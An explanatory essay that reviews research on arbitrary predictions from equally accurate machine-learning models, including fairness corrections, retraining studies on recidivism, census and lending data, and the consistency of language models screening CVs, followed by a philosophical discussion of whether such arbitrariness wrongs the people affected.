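Long and colleagues measured how much arbitrariness real fairness corrections add. They trained ten models of each type that differed only in their random seeds, applied several corrections to each model, and compared the results. In one task, they predicted students' performance with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Before correction, the models mostly agreed with each other. After correction, the predictions were still consistent for roughly half of the students, but for about 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. The usual comparison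 of accuracy with group disparity would have shown only an improvement.

They found a similar pattern in the records of 50,000 people who took Brazil's national high school exam. The models predicted whether each person would score above the median, and the researchers compared white and Asian students with everyone else. The corrections reduced the disparity from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%.

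Two of the correction methods, Reduction and Rejection, made arbitrariness much more uneven across students. Reduction trains a series of models with different penalties for mistakes and combines them at random. Rejection changes predictions for people near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. Compared with before correction, scores varied less across the ten models for the half of students whose scores were steadiest, and much more for the other half.

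Part of this increase comes from the way Long and colleagues measured it. Rejection returns a yes or no, and most of Reduction's scores are close to 0 or 1, while the uncorrected models produce many scores in between. If someone's scores range from 0.48 to 0.52, converting them to 0s and 1s greatly increases their standard deviation without changing any prediction. To check for this, they also converted the uncorrected scores to 0s and 1s. The resulting spread was about the same as for a mild version of Rejection that left a disparity of 0.26.

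There is good evidence that the correction itself added variation, beyond what the conversion explained. Apart from people whose predictions were steady both before and after correction, the largest group had received the same yes-or-no prediction from every uncorrected model. After correction, their scores had a median standard deviation of about 0.15. That variation may often have been too small to reverse a prediction, since the standard deviation would be 0.32 if nine models gave someone a score of 0 and the tenth gave a score of 1.

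The amount of arbitrariness also depended little on how strictly the researchers limited the disparity. Models with strict and loose limits had a similar spread of scores, and both differed clearly from the uncorrected models. This suggests that arbitrariness depends more on the method of correction than on how equal the groups become.

Another method, Leveraging, supports that explanation. On the Brazilian data, the models it corrected agreed on 90% of students, and Long and colleagues concluded that it raised no concern about arbitrariness. That is a little generous, since one student in ten still received conflicting predictions. Across the datasets, Leveraging left scores about as steady as before with logistic regression and with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. With random forests, the least consistent scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, as they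 did with the other corrections. Reducing group disparity therefore doesn't always make predictions much more arbitrary, but a developer can't tell whether it has by measuring the disparity.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) found that greatly reducing a group disparity left arbitrariness almost unchanged. It examined hybrid models, which use a simple, readable rule for some people and a more complex model for the rest. One group may get the readable rule more often than another, and equally good hybrids can give it to different people. Reducing the gap between groups often made the predictions fairer too, with little effect on accuracy. The experiment measured arbitrariness in who got a readable rule, not in the models' predictions.

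## What retraining experiments have found

Estimates of how many people receive arbitrary predictions differ widely, partly because some outcomes are harder to predict than others and partly because researchers vary different parts of the learning process.

### How many people receive arbitrary predictions

Cooper and colleagues used bootstrapping to train 101 models on each dataset. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test records, and the results barely changed.

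With random forests trained on the COMPAS records, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that the outputs of at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority prediction for each of them. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, which is about what coin tosses would produce.

The same method gave far steadier predictions on Adult, a set of US census records long used to predict whether someone has a high income. Most people in it had a self-consistency above 0.9, which means that for each of them, at most five of the 101 models disagreed with the rest.

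One reason is that income is easier to predict. The random forests were wrong about 17% of people in the Adult data, while models of reoffending are typically wrong about a third of the time. Accurate models can disagree only so often, so an error rate of 17% keeps average self-consistency above roughly 0.72, while a rate of 35% would let it fall to about 0.55. Adult also has several times as many records, so redrawing them changes the models less.

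The choice of random forests also matters, because they can fit their training sample so closely that a new sample can change their predictions a great deal. Marx and colleagues' 1,100 logistic regression models, which differed in their settings, produced conflicting predictions for only 10% of people in a COMPAS dataset. Cooper and colleagues' figure of one half describes random forests trained on redrawn samples of these records, and a court that used a simpler method might find much less arbitrariness.

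The problem also occurs in medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small changes in training altered predictions for individual patients, even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

### A milder result from Catalonia

Singh and Castillo believe theirs is the first study of predictive multiplicity in a real system for predicting reoffending. They tested their models on 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019 and whose outcomes they could establish in 2024. Starting from ten random seeds, they searched for models that were nearly as accurate as the best they had found and had small differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of one percentage point, they found 78 such models.

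These models all agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and their average self-consistency was 91%. In theory, models with a 35% error rate could have an average self-consistency of only about 54%. The most accurate models that Singh and Castillo found before they searched for smaller group differences had about that error rate on the test data. Agreement also stayed well above the theoretical minimum when they raised the tolerance to five points, and when they picked smaller sets of 5 to 25 models at random.

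The models agreed so often because they mostly misjudged the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped the models agree. Every model had to avoid negative weights and have similarly small group differences, whereas earlier studies required only accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but extra requirements don't always reduce disagreement. In Long and colleagues' example, a fairness requirement replaced one clearly best threshold with two equally good ones.

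The 91% isn't directly comparable with the COMPAS results. All 78 models learned from the same records, so the experiment did not measure how predictions vary with the records a prison system happens to have. Redrawing the records would probably have lowered agreement. The models were also short lists of whole-number weights, which are less flexible than random forests. Singh and Castillo did not check whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given inmate's prediction, so the true ambiguity may be higher than 30%.

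The study is good evidence that multiplicity can be much milder than the worst case. Even so, roughly 560 of the 1,881 people received a classification that depended on which of the 78 models the prison used.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Ul Haq and colleagues found that language models can give the same CV different results without retraining. Their November 2026 study compared four models over seven runs on 572 CVs from 11 occupations, with one job description for each. Every model answered the same seven questions about topics such as required skills and experience, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a fit.

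GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol chose one answer to each question. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return a probability for every possible answer.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | JEV | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a CV's scores across runs | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdicts that differed from the CV's usual verdict | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Top-five candidates missing from the shortlist in an average run | 29.6% | 18.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
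| Chance of scoring a suitable CV above an unsuitable one | 65% | 64% | 63% | 52% |

The 11 jobs had 55 shortlist places between them. In an average run, GPT-6 Luna left out about 16 of the 55 candidates with the best average scores, GPT-6.1 Sol left out about 10, and JEV left out fewer than two.

Part of the difference comes from how the models answer. If a GPT model changes its answer about required skills by one level, the candidate's score moves by at least 7.5 points, which can move the candidate past several rivals. A small change in JEV's probabilities moves the score by only a fraction of a point.

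The last row of the table comes from a separate set of 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, already labelled for whether the candidate was suitable. Guessing would score 50%. Laya, the only model that never changed its answers, did no better than chance by the researchers' test. Adding a single line with a name or a demographic detail to a CV that Laya had shortlisted also pushed it out of the top five between 12% and 24% of the time. Repeating an identical request would not reveal either weakness. The other three models did slightly better than chance, so they may have had little basis for ranking one candidate fifth and another sixth.

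Changing how a CV presents the same qualifications can also reverse a decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used invented candidates with known levels of competence and several CVs for each, which varied in wording, structure and polish. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the six setups tested at identifying stronger candidates, yet these changes reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates, and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. Both are small, older models, so current ones may do better.

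### The order in which candidates appear

Language models can also favour a candidate because of where the CV appears in a list. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which CV in a pair was stronger. They showed pairs to four language models in both orders. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

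When the stronger CV came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. The models could also declare a tie, so this result doesn't quite support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. The researchers also tested groups of four CVs in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it came last.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. They sent 40,726 requests about job, loan and medical cases to five models. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. The two studies used different models and instructions, so an applicant couldn't safely infer from them whether it is better to be listed first or last.

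Sensitivity to order is different from run-to-run chance. Suppose a model always picks whichever of two CVs comes second. If an employer repeats the request with the CVs in the same order, the same candidate wins every time, and self-consistency across runs is 1. If the employer swaps the CVs, the other candidate wins every time. The employer would therefore find the problem by trying both orders, but not by repeating the same request.

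If the employer orders the CVs randomly for each job, a CV's position works much like any other source of chance. But if the employer always sorts by surname, the same people are at a disadvantage for every job. Because surnames vary with ethnicity, that disadvantage could also fall more heavily on some ethnic groups.

Allowing ties removes some of these arbitrary choices. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, the models declared a tie every time the applications were identical except for a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that forcing models to rank identical applications would produce an arbitrary answer in which only position had a systematic effect. But real applicants don't submit identical CVs, and Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models do not reliably decline to choose between equally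 qualified candidates.

### Whether some groups receive more arbitrary predictions

Cooper and colleagues compared the full distributions of self-consistency in two groups. At each level of self-consistency, they took the difference between the two groups' shares below that level, then added up these differences across all levels. The total is zero if the distributions are identical and about 0.5 if they are as different as possible.

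The distance between racial groups in the COMPAS data was only 0.007. Arbitrary predictions were common, but about equally common in each group. The distance between men and women in the Adult data was 0.127, and predictions were more arbitrary for men. The paper elsewhere gives 0.063 for what appears to be the same comparison, but both figures are far larger than the COMPAS figure.

A likely explanation is that far fewer women than men in the Adult data have high incomes. Most women's scores would then be well below the threshold, where a new training sample rarely changes the prediction. This stability isn't necessarily an advantage. If a lender approved only people its model predicted would have high incomes, it would refuse many women whichever model it used, while more of the men would be approved under some models but not others.

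Cooper and colleagues rarely found large group differences in arbitrariness in their other datasets. Singh and Castillo also found agreement well above the theoretical minimum in every subgroup they examined. Some of those subgroups were small, however, and women accounted for only 655 of the 17,542 releases in their data.

### Whether chance creates the disparities that audits report

Retraining can change a model's group disparities as well as its predictions for individuals. Cooper and colleagues found that each group's error rate could vary widely between models trained for the same task. A researcher who trains only a few models might therefore report a disparity that would shrink or reverse if the models were trained on another sample of the same records.

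When they averaged the error rates of many models, most disparities fell to a few percentage points. They also combined the models into ensembles that abstained from predicting for people with a self-consistency below 0.75. Their super ensemble combined models in two stages and abstained less often than the simple ensemble. The table gives three of their results, with the gap between groups in percentage points.

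| | Average of single models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positive rate: non-white and white defendants | 14.7% and 12.6% (gap 2.1) | 11.4% and 8.4% (gap 3.0) | 12.9% and 11.1% (gap 1.8) |
| New York mortgages, false negative rate: Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | 10.1% and 9.4% (gap 0.7) | 3.3% and 2.2% (gap 1.1) | 8.0% and 5.8% (gap 2.2) |
| Adult, false negative rate: men and women | 11.6% and 5.3% (gap 6.3) | 7.6% and 3.5% (gap 4.1) | 10.7% and 4.9% (gap 5.8) |

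Adult was one of only two datasets where the gaps were not small. Small datasets are especially likely to give unstable results, so Cooper and colleagues also tested 2017 mortgage records from New York (244,107 entries) and Texas (576,978 entries). The gaps were small there too. They had set out to study arbitrariness and did not expect to find such small gaps. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported in benchmark studies may come from testing too few models, though they agree that reliable disparities in real systems still matter.

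The result gives researchers strong reason to be cautious about claiming that a fairness correction works. If the original disparity came from an unlucky sample, training another model might remove it without any correction. The result is weaker evidence about whether a system in use is fair.

An average across models can hide disparities that go in opposite directions. Suppose half of the models have a false positive rate eight points higher for Black defendants, and the other half have one eight points higher for white defendants. The average gap is zero, but every model has a gap of eight points. A court that adopts one of these models will have that model's gap in its predictions until it replaces the model. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that no single model necessarily achieves the average.

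The table suggests that the small gaps come more from averaging than from the ensembles. The average gaps for COMPAS and New York mortgages were already small, and the simple ensemble made both larger.

The ensembles' error rates also leave out the people for whom they abstained. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the simple ensemble would have abstained for almost half of the people. In the Adult data, the error rate was close to 40% among people for whom the simple ensemble abstained and 8% among the rest. Someone still has to decide the difficult cases, and any disparity in those decisions would not appear in the table. But abstention can't explain the small gaps in the first column, because those averages include everyone.

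Measuring gaps in percentage points can make an ensemble look fairer simply because it makes fewer mistakes. In the Adult data, the simple ensemble reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates from 6.3 points to 4.1, but the men's rate remained about 2.2 times the women's in all three columns. For New York mortgages, it cut the false negative rate by about two-thirds or more for both Hispanic applicants and everyone else, but the ratio of the Hispanic applicants' rate to everyone else's rose from 1.07 to 1.5.

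The small gaps in the COMPAS row also don't refute ProPublica's finding that the tool's false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Cooper and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else. Grouping ProPublica's counts the same way gives a false positive rate of 38% (933 of 2,475) for non-white defendants. The gap with white defendants falls from 21 points to 14, though no one's score changes.

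The remaining difference is between the predictions of models that Cooper and colleagues trained and the scores that COMPAS gave, which ProPublica analysed. Retraining other models can't show that the COMPAS scores were fair. The 21-point gap is also unlikely to be an accident of which defendants were in the data, since it is about 13 times its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary between samples of defendants. Chance may have affected how the vendor developed COMPAS, but defendants still faced the disparity that the finished tool produced.

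### Whether an audit would give the same result twice

Many auditors of hiring tools change only the name on a CV and check whether the result changes. This works well if the model always gives the same answer to the same CV, but language models often don't. Ul Haq and colleagues added a line to each CV stating or suggesting the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin. With GPT-6 Luna, the added lines pushed between 24.5% and 50% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five, depending on the detail added. Rerunning the model on unchanged CVs displaced 29.6%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the added lines displaced between 3.7% and 14.8%, less than the 18.3% displaced by a rerun.

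An auditor who ran each version only once could mistake this noise for discrimination, or miss discrimination hidden by it. Neither GPT model showed a reliable difference in average scores between groups, but that doesn't rule out a small one. JEV's steadier scores made small differences easier to detect. For example, names suggesting an Asian background lowered its scores by an average of 0.11 points out of 100 compared with names suggesting a white background.

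Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, and none showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to be sure it was larger. They set the models to choose the most probable word each time, but two of the services still introduced some randomness. The margins of error don't account for this, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

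The researchers also nearly reported a bias that their own audit had created. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, candidates with Black names seemed to do 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

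*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared CVs that were identical except for the name and found that racial bias reversed between generations of language models. The bias also depended on the model and the prompt. An employer that updates its model therefore can't assume that an earlier audit, however careful, still applies.

An audit result can change even when the model and the records stay the same. In *Same Model, Different People*, researchers used Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, to predict whether each of 20,000 people was employed, based on their census records. The model passed a criterion if the gap between men and women was at most five percentage points. With precise 32-bit arithmetic, it failed on two criteria. The gap in the rate of positive predictions was 5.7 points, and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates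 was 5.2 points. With software that used 8-bit numbers, the gaps fell to 4.2 and 3.9 points, and the model passed on both.

The 8-bit version wasn't clearly fairer. It predicted that 54% of people were employed, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version. When the researchers adjusted its threshold so that both versions made the same number of positive predictions, its gap in positive predictions rose to 5.4 points, and it failed that criterion again.

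The original failure was also uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap in positive predictions was 4.3 to 7.0 points, so a different sample of people could easily have produced a pass. Across the models and tasks in the study, less precise configurations changed 8 of the 22 pass-or-fail results whose intervals included the five-point limit, and none of the other 58. These counts cover the thresholds the researchers had fixed in advance. At a threshold they explored later, a smaller language model's result changed even though its entire interval was above the limit.

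## Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person

An arbitrary prediction does not always lead to an arbitrary decision. A judge who sees a high-risk flag may have independent reasons to release the defendant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, notes that researchers have rarely tested whether conflicting predictions lead their users to conflicting decisions. The question of whether the person is wronged arises when the predictions do have this effect, or when nobody reviews them.

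### Senses of "arbitrary"

People call decisions arbitrary for different reasons. A decision may be unpredictable, as when a lender's standards change every week. It may be unconstrained by rules, as when an official can refuse a permit on a whim. It may be inconsistent, as when two people with the same record get different answers. Or it may lack a good reason, as when a coach picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. That coach is predictable, follows a rule and treats everyone in blue sneakers alike, so a decision can be arbitrary in one sense but not the others.

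Retraining experiments measure one way a prediction can lack a reason. When 100 models split evenly on whether a defendant will reoffend, the records and the training method don't support either prediction over the other. The other senses of "arbitrary" mostly don't apply, because each model is a fixed rule that gives the same answer for everyone with the same details.

However, the experiments wouldn't expose the coach. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a pool of runners in which the slower ones happen to prefer red sneakers. Models trained on different samples from that pool might all learn to reject red sneakers. Every runner's self-consistency would be 1, even though the rule would be useless outside that pool. High self-consistency therefore doesn't show that anyone had a good reason to use the learning process.

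If a decision-maker keeps retraining its model, the experiments also measure how often actual people with the same record get different decisions. Suppose a lender trains a new model every month, and half of the possible models would refuse applicants with a certain record. Two people with that record who apply in different months then have a 50% chance of getting opposite decisions.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use "arbitrary" differently. They call a choice arbitrary if nobody thought about it, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance. By that definition, a developer who knew that several models were equally good and picked one at random would not be choosing arbitrarily. But the defendant's result would be just as unstable, and the developer would still have no reason for it.

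### Arguments that arbitrariness is unfair in itself

Cooper and colleagues write that the arbitrariness in their experiments is intuitively unfair, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have largely overlooked it. In their view, a learning process that splits evenly on a defendant isn't confident enough to justify either prediction. The textbook chapter offers arguments that could support this intuition. (Solon Barocas is an author of that chapter, of Cooper and colleagues' paper and of *Model Multiplicity*, so the three are not independent voices.)

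One argument starts from the principle that similar people should get similar decisions unless there is a reason to treat them differently. Someone who is denied a loan can reasonably ask why a person with much the same record got one. If the only difference is the month they applied, the lender has no good answer.

Arbitrary decisions can also make it harder for people to plan. Black and colleagues describe a lender that tells a rejected applicant that earning another $10,000 a year would have been enough. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant has earned the extra money, the advice may no longer hold. Even without retraining, another equally accurate model might have offered the applicant an easier way to get approved. Ganesh and colleagues note that arbitrary choices during development can determine whether someone has a realistic way to change a result.

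The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper on this subject, adds that the ability to plan matters most to people who already have little control over their lives. Its example is Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Many victims lacked the legal and technical knowledge to explain what the algorithm had got wrong. Robodebt shows how much harm an unreliable decision can do to people who can't easily challenge it, although the problem there was error rather than disagreement between models.

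The most important argument, made by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, is that when the stakes are high, respect for the people affected requires a decision-maker to justify its method. Institutions may choose their own goals, but in their view this does not allow them to treat people however they like. An employer who hired by tossing a coin would fail to take the applicants' interests seriously, even if the applicants could apply elsewhere.

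They also discuss tools that predict which children are at risk of abuse. They say that if such a tool's output were random, using it to separate families would clearly be illegitimate, and even cruel. They ask how accurate a tool must be before its use becomes legitimate. The same question applies to individuals, because a tool can be fairly accurate overall and still make nearly random predictions for some families, as Cooper and colleagues' random forests did for some defendants.

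Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan answer the objection that human decisions are arbitrary too by arguing that machine learning usually replaces a bureaucracy rather than one person's judgement. Bureaucracies adopted written rules, stated reasons and appeals partly because individual officials were inconsistent and hard to understand. An institution that replaces its officials with a model therefore shouldn't use the arbitrariness of human decisions as a reason to drop those protections.

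The coin-tossing employer has no justification for the method as a whole. Black and colleagues argue that choosing between good models also requires a reason. Lenders could once defend a model as the most accurate, assuming that no other model was equally accurate. If many models are equally accurate, accuracy doesn't explain why the lender used one that refuses a particular applicant instead of one that would approve them. Black and colleagues call this a loss of justifiability.

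### Creel and Hellman's argument

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They focus on employers and lenders, and consider each sense of "arbitrary" separately.

An applicant might complain that a decision was unpredictable. Applicants have an interest in being able to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that they have a general right to predictable decisions. If someone spends time applying because an employer advertised certain qualifications, their reliance on the advertisement, or an implied promise, may give them a claim that the employer should use those criteria. Creel and Hellman are unsure even of this. They don't think an employer wrongs three strong candidates if it interviews them, realises that the advertisement misdescribed the job, and hires someone with different qualities.

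Algorithms are unlikely to be arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained, because an algorithm is a set of rules. Creel and Hellman deny that a decision is arbitrary in a way that wrongs applicants just because they don't understand the rules. They think laws that require lenders to explain refusals have other purposes. An explanation can expose a forbidden reason such as race, show applicants what to improve, or let them correct a mistake, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened.

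The remaining complaint is that the decision was unreasonable, which depends on whose interests the reasons for it must serve. A lender might have a duty to serve the public or the borrower, but then the wrong would be breaking that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore treat an arbitrary decision as one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly.

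To prove that a decision was arbitrary in this sense, a borrower has to show that another method would have served the lender better across all its cases. Showing that the lender misjudged the borrower isn't enough, because every method makes mistakes. But if the lender had good evidence for its method, using it was reasonable even if the method later performed badly.

Creel and Hellman find this complaint very odd when it is stated precisely, because it implies that the lender owes other people a duty to do what is likely to be good for itself. People should consider how their actions affect others, but this doesn't oblige them to pursue their own goals efficiently. A lender that refuses good customers out of foolishness doesn't wrong them by being foolish.

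A decision can also be wrong without being irrational. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race wrongs them even if race correlates with something the employer cares about.

Creel and Hellman extend the same argument to the demand to treat like cases alike. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen's point that people are alike or unalike only for some purpose. A short woman and a tall man who are equally good at making widgets are alike for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. If the factory's algorithm selects the woman and rejects the man, it has treated like cases differently. But the factory's mistake was to miss a good worker, so the complaint is again that it served its own ends badly.

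Creel and Hellman's conclusion has exceptions. A decision-maker who breaks a promise, or who invites people to rely on certain criteria and then ignores them, may wrong those people. In criminal justice, the interests at stake create a duty to be accurate, so the argument largely doesn't apply to the defendants in the COMPAS data, as Creel and Hellman recognise. They also object when the same arbitrary rule excludes someone from many opportunities, which they consider a separate wrong.

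Their argument succeeds against the claim that everyone has a general right to efficient decisions, but it may misdescribe the borrower's complaint. Suppose a driver blocks a road for an hour. The people stuck behind have little to complain about if the driver was saving someone's life, but they have a serious complaint if the driver had no purpose. Their complaint is that the delay set back their interests and nothing outweighed it, not that the driver should have pursued some purpose more efficiently. A borrower could make the same complaint about a pointless refusal.

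Creel and Hellman could answer that the people on the road had a right to use it, while the borrower had no right to the loan. The real disagreement seems to be over whether this difference matters. If refusing someone a benefit needs no justification, a bad reason for refusing is no worse than a good one, apart from reasons such as race that are wrong in themselves. This answer is more persuasive for a small lender than for a court deciding whether to jail someone, since the defendant already has a right to liberty.

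### When the models are equally good

Creel and Hellman's definition of arbitrariness doesn't fit a choice between equally good models. Under that definition, a borrower can show that a lender acted arbitrarily only by identifying a method that would have served the lender better. If all the available models are equally good, there is no better one to identify, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. But a borrower whom half the models would approve and half would refuse may have a complaint that isn't about efficiency. The lender had a reason to use a model of that quality, but no reason to prefer one that refused this borrower.

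They come closest to this case when they discuss a lender that decides by lottery. They imagine an applicant who objects that anyone who denies them something important should have some reason, even a selfish one. They answer that the lender may have a reason for holding the lottery, such as a belief that lotteries are fair. That answer suits a deliberate lottery. A lender that never noticed its models were tied can't give it, but can still cite the model's accuracy. Either reason explains why the lender used its procedure, but not why this applicant was denied, which is what the applicant wanted to know.

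The argument about like cases has a similar gap. The widget factory could improve its algorithm, but the lender that retrains every month may have no better model to switch to. Two applicants with identical records can still get opposite answers if they apply in different months. Creel and Hellman could reply that the lender consistently follows the rule "use the current model". But a judge who decided cases by mood could claim the same kind of consistency. The lender has a good reason to retrain, because old records go out of date, but that reason doesn't favour either applicant.

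Much therefore depends on whether a good reason for the procedure is enough to justify each decision. *Transparency As Design Publicity* argues that if a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree and an institution uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on mistaken predictions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on predictions has to accept the risk that some borrowers will get loans and default, and that some innocent students will be accused of cheating.

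Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, want algorithms to help people understand why a decision is correct. This is hard when equally good models split evenly on a person's case. A lender could explain exactly how its model reached a refusal, but there would be an equally good explanation of how another model approved the loan.

If using a good model is enough to justify a decision, as the argument for relying on the procedure holds, then the lender is justified in either refusing or granting the loan, because one good model supports refusing it and another supports granting it. "Justified" then means only that the lender was allowed to refuse. That may be enough for a lender, but a court that jails someone before trial usually needs to show more than that it was allowed to choose either way.

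The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work Black and colleagues discuss, argues that a person has no right to be judged by one model rather than another that is equally accurate. Black and colleagues agree, but reply that a model's accuracy doesn't oblige the person to accept that model either. The two claims are compatible. Kim's point defeats a rejected loan applicant's complaint if the applicant has to prove a right to the loan, but if the lender has to justify the refusal, Black and colleagues' point means that accuracy alone isn't enough.

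When there isn't enough of something for everyone who deserves it, it can be enough to justify the selection procedure without giving a reason for choosing one person over another. If an employer has one job and two equally good candidates, it must reject one of them, and that candidate can't reasonably demand a reason why the other was chosen, since there isn't one. Pretrial detention is different because a court can release two defendants as easily as one. If the state has to justify locking someone up, evidence that supports release equally well isn't enough.

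A defender of the court could point out that the threshold already reflects the relative harms of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone, so detaining a person whose risk is exactly at the threshold doesn't ignore their interests. This is a good reply when models disagree because the person's risk is close to the threshold. But models can also disagree because the records include very few similar people, and then the court doesn't know whether the person's risk is close to the threshold.

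An institution can excuse many ordinary mistakes by saying it couldn't have known which predictions would be wrong. It can't say this about arbitrary predictions, because it can measure self-consistency before deciding. If a court knows its models split evenly on a defendant and detains that defendant anyway because of one model's answer, it has ignored a warning about that particular person. A court that never checked has a better excuse, but checking takes little effort compared with the harm of a month in jail.

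However, the existence of another model isn't enough to justify the complaint. Black and colleagues say that, in theory, for any person, some equally accurate model would reverse the prediction, so everyone would have the same complaint. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) calls the choice among equally justified models "arbitrary in a troubling sense" when it changes what happens to individuals. The choice should trouble us much more when an ordinary run of the same process could easily have given the opposite result.

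### Four applicants

Comparing four invented loan applicants helps separate complaints about arbitrariness from complaints about error. A lender could have trained any of 101 equally good models, and it refuses all four applicants based on the one it adopted.

| Applicant | Models that would refuse | What the applicant would have done with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 101 of 101 | Defaulted |
| Ben | 101 of 101 | Repaid it |
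| Carla | 51 of 101 | Repaid it |
| Dan | 51 of 101 | Defaulted |

Anna has no complaint about error or arbitrariness, because the lender judged her correctly and any of the models would have led to the same decision. She could still object if the models relied on something they shouldn't, such as her race.

Ben can complain that the lender was wrong about him. The lender can answer that its evidence pointed against him no matter how it trained the model. Any further complaint would have to be about the evidence itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a highly skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other people with red sports cars have more accidents. The driver could argue that the insurer should have considered driving skill, but whether it should have depends partly on how expensive and intrusive collecting that information would be.

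Carla can complain of both error and arbitrariness. The lender can't tell her that the evidence was clearly against her, since 50 of its 101 possible models would have approved her. But she isn't obviously worse off than Ben, because another lender with similar data and methods would probably refuse him too, and she would have roughly an even chance there. Her case differs from his in that the lender had more reason to doubt its prediction.

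Whether arbitrariness is itself grounds for complaint depends on Dan's case. A lender with a perfect predictor would also have refused him, so he can't say that he lost a loan he should have had, and defaulting might have left him worse off. If a decision wrongs someone only when it gives them a worse result than a correct decision would have, Dan has no complaint. Arbitrariness would then matter only as a sign that a prediction may be wrong.

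Inconsistent predictions are a useful sign of error. In Cooper and colleagues' census data, the error rate was far higher among the people with the least consistent predictions, so some of the unease about arbitrary predictions is probably unease about mistakes.

But Dan can still say that the lender had no adequate basis for refusing him and was right by luck. Similarly, suppose a jury can't decide what the evidence shows, tosses a coin and convicts a defendant who did commit the crime. The verdict is correct, but most people would agree that the jury wronged the defendant, who had a right to a verdict based on the evidence. The appropriate remedy would be a new trial, not an acquittal. So an arbitrary decision can wrong someone even when it is correct, at least where the person has a right to a decision based on evidence.

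It is much less clear that a loan applicant has such a right. Creel and Hellman would say that Dan has none unless the lender promised him one. On Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's view, the lender owes him a justified method because a loan can matter so much. Even if they are right, he could only ask the lender to reconsider, not demand the loan, and he might reasonably decide that the complaint wasn't worth making.

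When the lender decides, it can see that the models are almost evenly split on both Carla and Dan, but it doesn't know which of them will repay. So if it owes Carla a closer look, it has to give Dan one too, whether or not he would have a legitimate complaint if he didn't get one.

### Public and private decision-makers

Governments have a stronger duty to give reasons than most private companies because they can jail people or take away their benefits, and people usually can't turn to a competing government. *Arbitrariness* (Endicott, 2014) defines arbitrariness as a lack of reason, and arbitrary government as rule by the mere will of the rulers. Endicott notes that a parent can sometimes justify a decision with "Because I said so", but that a similar power in a political community would be tyranny.

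Endicott also warns against calling every poor public decision arbitrary. India's Supreme Court struck down a first-come, first-served sale of mobile phone spectrum because it thought an auction would have served the public better. Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the federal government acted arbitrarily when it ended a legal exemption for a supervised drug clinic in Vancouver, because the exemption promoted health and safety. Endicott objects that this reasoning makes any decision arbitrary if another would have served its purpose better, which gives judges control over policy.

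This supports part of Creel and Hellman's argument. A county that buys a slightly less accurate risk tool than it could have may have made a poor choice, but it hasn't governed arbitrarily. A defendant has a different complaint when half of the equally good models predict one outcome and half predict the other, since the county had no better model to choose. The defendant's case also fits Endicott's definition of arbitrary government poorly, because a random draw of training records isn't anyone's will. Cooper similarly observes that chance in machine learning can produce kinds of arbitrariness that the law doesn't usually consider.

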